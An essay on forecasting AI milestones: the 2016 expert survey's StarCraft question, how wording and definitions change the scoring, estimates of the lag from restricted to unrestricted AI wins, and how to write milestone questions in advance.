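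In May and June 2016, 352 machine-learning researchers answered a survey. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists the 32 AI tasks it covered. Each researcher saw only a few of them. One task was to beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time, "given a video of the screen". The median answers were a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2021 and 90% by 2026.

AlphaStar's wins in December 2018 did not settle the question because the program received lists of units instead of the screen image, as Korzekwa pointed out in 2019. The later Grandmaster version also received lists of units.

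The median date depends on how one combines the answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) gives 2022 as the year when the chance reaches 50%, based on answers from 24 researchers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives two other versions of the 2016 forecast, which reach 50% in mid-2022 and early 2023. The answers also depended on how the question was asked. Researchers asked for the year when the chance would reach 90% said 2026, but those asked for the chance for 2026 said 70%.

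All these dates have passed, and no public system appears to have met the condition. Alexander reports in *Through a Glass Darkly* that the median moved to 2025 when AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, and that date has also passed. Recent work on StarCraft mostly tests other things. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, McPheeters (2026) gave language models an hour each to write a program that plays the original StarCraft. The best model's programs won 7% of their games against three of the strongest human-written programs. This result is weak evidence of how well an AI could play StarCraft II from the screen after months of training.

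The survey's definition of success makes the question even harder to settle. A task counted as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year, whether or not any lab wanted to. A public match could prove that playing from the screen is feasible, but the lack of one doesn't prove otherwise, because it may have been feasible for years without anyone demonstrating it.

### How one event becomes a hit or a miss

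Accounts of the survey soon left out the screen condition. In the 2017 paper's table of tasks, the StarCraft description breaks off after "at least 50", probably because the typesetting software treated the percent sign as the start of a comment. Lubin, reporting the results for the website Inverse, wrote that AI would likely "beat us at Starcraft" after six years. Anyone who knew only that version could reasonably have concluded in 2019 that AI had reached this milestone more than three years early.

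Whether AI counts as superhuman at StarCraft can depend on the definition. In *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, Korzekwa says AI reached the superhuman level in 2018, although he had written that the survey question was still open. The two statements are compatible because he used a looser definition for the 2018 date, and he notes that the comparison depends on how narrowly one defines the task.

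The choice of definition can completely change a forecaster's record. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score,

(forecast probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% by 2026 scores 0.01 if AlphaStar counts and 0.81 if it does not. Random guesses would average 0.33.

Vague wording also makes a forecast hard to interpret before the deadline. Suppose someone thinks AI has an 80% chance of beating the best players with any interface and a 30% chance of doing so from the screen. If the judge is equally likely to apply either standard, the best forecast is

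0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%,

which is not what the forecaster believes about either event.

Poker had the opposite problem. In the 2016 survey, the median forecast for when AI would play well enough to win the World Series of Poker was 2019. That year, a program called Pluribus beat professionals, including a former World Series champion. Alexander reports that all three judges counted this as success, although Pluribus had not entered the tournament. Yet experts in the 2022 survey predicted that AI would reach the same milestone in 2027. Alexander takes this as a sign that they forecast badly. Some may not have heard of Pluribus, and others may have thought that only a tournament would count.

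Wording can have a far larger effect. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. When they asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, and they could not explain the gap.

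### Measuring the lag

When an AI wins under a restriction, the useful quantity to forecast is the lag, the time until an AI also wins without that restriction. The lag may differ greatly between restrictions on the same system:

| Restriction | First win | First test without it | Result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five: five invulnerable couriers | August 2018 | August 2018 | Lost twice, then beat professionals in October | 2 months |
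| Maths olympiad: experts translated the problems, and the AI had days to solve them | 2024 | 2025 | Gold-medal standard within the human time limit | 1 year |
| AI research: two-hour limit | 2024 | 2024 | Lost to experts with 32 hours; won a different test with 120 hours in October 2026 | About 2 years |
| AlphaStar: whole-map view and fast bursts | December 2018 | January 2019 | Lost; still not shown to be better than top professionals in October | Over 10 months |
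| Go programs: opponents who knew no attack | March 2016 | 2022–23 | Lost to a strong amateur; new attacks still worked in 2024 | Over 8 years |
| OpenAI Five: 17 heroes | April 2019 | Never | Project ended | Unknown |

The olympiad is the clearest case. Margondai and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42 in 2024, enough for a silver medal, after experts had translated the problems into formal language. A year later, a newer system read the problems in ordinary language and scored 35. The "first win" there was a medal-standard score, not a victory over the best contestants, but the newer system scored higher without either restriction.

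The three known lags average about a year, but that average is too optimistic because it leaves out the restrictions that AI had not overcome when testing stopped. Statisticians call such cases censored: the lag is longer than the observed time, but nobody knows by how much. If a restriction is equally likely to fall in any year, the standard estimate is

mean lag = total time observed / number of restrictions that fell.

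The estimated mean lag is (0.2 + 1 + 2 + 0.8 + 8) / 3 = 4 years. The chance that a restriction is lifted within a year is then 22%, compared with 61% if one uses only the three known lags.

Six hand-picked cases are far too few to support a forecast, and Go accounts for two-thirds of the total time. Without Go, the estimate would be 16 months. The Dota hero pool adds nothing to the calculation, because OpenAI retired the system two days after the match. But the correction matters for any larger collection of cases, since developers are more likely to announce that they have removed a restriction than that they have given up trying to remove it.

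A trend can also provide an estimate. Margondai and colleagues cite METR's finding that the length of task AI can complete half the time, measured by how long people take, has doubled about every seven months. Half the time is a restriction of its own if the claim is that AI can do such tasks reliably. Suppose an AI has the same chance of going wrong in each minute of a task. If it completes tasks of length *t* half the time, it succeeds with probability *r* on tasks of length

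*t* · ln(*r*) / ln(0.5).

For 80% reliability, that is about a third of *t*, so the lag is 1.6 doublings, or 11 months. (Margondai and colleagues quote about a quarter, which would make the lag 14 months.) For 99%, it is 1/69 of *t*, and the lag is about three and a half years. Faster doubling would shorten both lags in proportion. The 99% figure is much less certain, because it assumes the model holds far beyond the range usually measured.

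### Expecting too much and too little

In early 2019, soon after DeepMind announced AlphaStar's wins, Korzekwa asked friends, colleagues and members of an online group when they expected a program to be clearly better than the best players under much stricter conditions, playing from the screen alone and at human speed. The median of the 20 usable answers was two years. Almost eight years later, nobody seems to have publicly shown such a program.

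This does not prove that the problem was harder than they thought, because DeepMind had already achieved its main publicity goal and the remaining work may not have interested other labs. But Korzekwa's question was about when people would see the program, so the delay counts against the forecast even if lack of interest caused it. A restricted win can delay an unrestricted one by making the game less attractive to researchers.

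Forecasts about mathematics have erred in the opposite direction. In the 2023 survey by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, experts gave AI an even chance of solving long-standing open problems, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by 2050. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, 2026). The next month, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem. A strict judge might still ask how much of that work people did, but on any ordinary reading the experts' estimate was more than two decades too late.

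The experts made similar mistakes about language models. Alexander reports that, by the judges' count, ChatGPT met five of the survey's milestones three months after the 2022 survey closed. The experts had expected these five to take between four and ten years.

ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly AI can now overcome an apparent barrier. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. On the standard set-up, the best published score rose to 30.2% in July and 79% in November. With its developer's memory features, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% eight months after the launch. Anyone who took the March scores as evidence of a lasting human advantage would have been badly wrong on either set-up.

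A forecast about ordinary jobs needs evidence from ordinary work, so the 100% result should not be treated as the arrival of general intelligence. Progress on the Remote Labor Index has also been very fast, but the best model still falls short on most projects.

### Early signals and false alarms

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics.

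The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published the same month, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

The dates 2030 and 2040 are not directly comparable, because Patel's is for AI matching the best experts and Erdil's is for full automation, which could come later even if both men agreed about everything else. The 2023 survey's 69-year gap between tasks and occupations shows how much such differences can matter. Still, Erdil's 20% for 2029 suggests they disagree about the next few years.

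Forecasters have good reason to treat a restricted win as an early sign that the full version is coming, because developers usually attempt the easier version first. Many restrictions also reflect a lack of time or money rather than a limit of the method, as most of those on OpenAI Five did. Margondai and colleagues find that AI has repeatedly gone from well below an expert baseline to matching or passing it within one to two years. They add that such crossings "are not reversed", although the amateur wins against Go programs are a partial counterexample.

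The same paper also contains much of the case for discounting claims of superiority. AI has passed experts mainly on bounded tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers. Mathematics is an extreme case because, unlike most jobs, it has exactly stated problems and proofs that a computer can check. Benchmark scores also overstate what systems can do in use, partly because questions leak and developers often test their own models.

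How far a forecast should move depends on how often restricted wins lead nowhere. Let *U* be the event that AI wins without the restriction within two years. After a restricted win,

new odds of *U* = old odds × P(restricted win | *U*) / P(restricted win | not *U*).

Suppose the old probability of *U* was 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and that a restricted win comes first in 90% of the cases where *U* happens. If restricted wins also occur in 30% of the other cases, seeing one triples the odds and raises the probability to 43%. If they occur in 80% of the other cases, the probability rises only to 22%. A restricted win can therefore be strong evidence in a field where such wins are rare, but almost no evidence in a field where they are common.

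On this reasoning, Patel's forecast for AI research has better support than his forecast for all fields. Much AI research consists of experiments with measurable results, and the best model beat the experts at this kind of work in TasteVal. But two models did worse on that test when the testers hid the scoring method, and models still fell short of the employee standard on Epoch AI's own work. Progress in mathematics is weaker evidence about work where nobody can quickly check an answer.

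### What a question should fix in advance

Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* describes a cycle in which people choose a test that seems to require intelligence, a machine passes it, and people decide that the test never required intelligence. Others then complain about moving goalposts. Fixing the conditions beforehand can settle whether the forecast was right, though it will not end arguments about intelligence.

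The 2016 StarCraft question was more careful than most because it specified the input. It still left a lot open:

| Condition | 2016 question | A stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Video of the screen | Video and sound |
| Speed | No limit | At most 18 actions in any five seconds |
| Opponents | The best players | Five of the world's top ten, after a month of practice against the program |
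| Score | At least half the games | At least 59 wins in 100 games |
| Program | Not specified | One fixed version, on all current tournament maps |
| Evidence | A lab could do it within a year | A public match with published recordings |
| Deadline and judge | Several dates, no judge | One date and a named judge |

Eighteen actions in five seconds is about 215 a minute, the lowest peak rate in combat at which Korzekwa saw a professional win. A program that wins 40% of its games in the long run has a 37% chance of winning at least half of a ten-game series, but less than a 3% chance of winning at least half of 100 games. The higher bar of 59 wins suits a claim that the program is better, not merely equal, because 59 is the lowest score in 100 games that rules out an even contest by the 95% standard.

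A question about a language model should name the test set-up, the spending limit, the number of attempts, and any help from people. For example, the answer to "Will an AI score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026?" is already yes on one set-up but not on the other. If the claim compares an AI with experts, the question should also say who the experts are, what tools they have, and whether the AI must beat their average or the best of them.

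The task may change before the deadline, as Dota 2 did when Valve changed the courier rule. Whoever writes the question should either name a version of the game or state that the judge will use whichever rules are current. They should also state what happens if a benchmark closes or its questions leak.

Finally, a forecaster should separate whether AI could do something from whether anyone will try:

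P(public win by the deadline) = P(a serious attempt) × P(win | a serious attempt).

If an attempt would succeed 80% of the time but has only a 10% chance of happening, the probability of a public win is 8%. A reader who saw only the 8% might think the forecaster doubted AI's ability. To avoid this, the 2016 survey asked researchers what would be feasible, but that left no way to check the answer. For example, they gave a 90% chance that AI would be able to beat the best human players at Angry Birds within six years. Alexander counted this as their one clear miss when he graded the survey, but the leading labs may not have seriously tried.

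Splitting the forecast into two questions would solve this problem. The first is whether a lab will make a public attempt under the stated conditions, and the second is whether any such attempt will succeed. If nobody tries, the judge should cancel the second question instead of scoring it as a failure.
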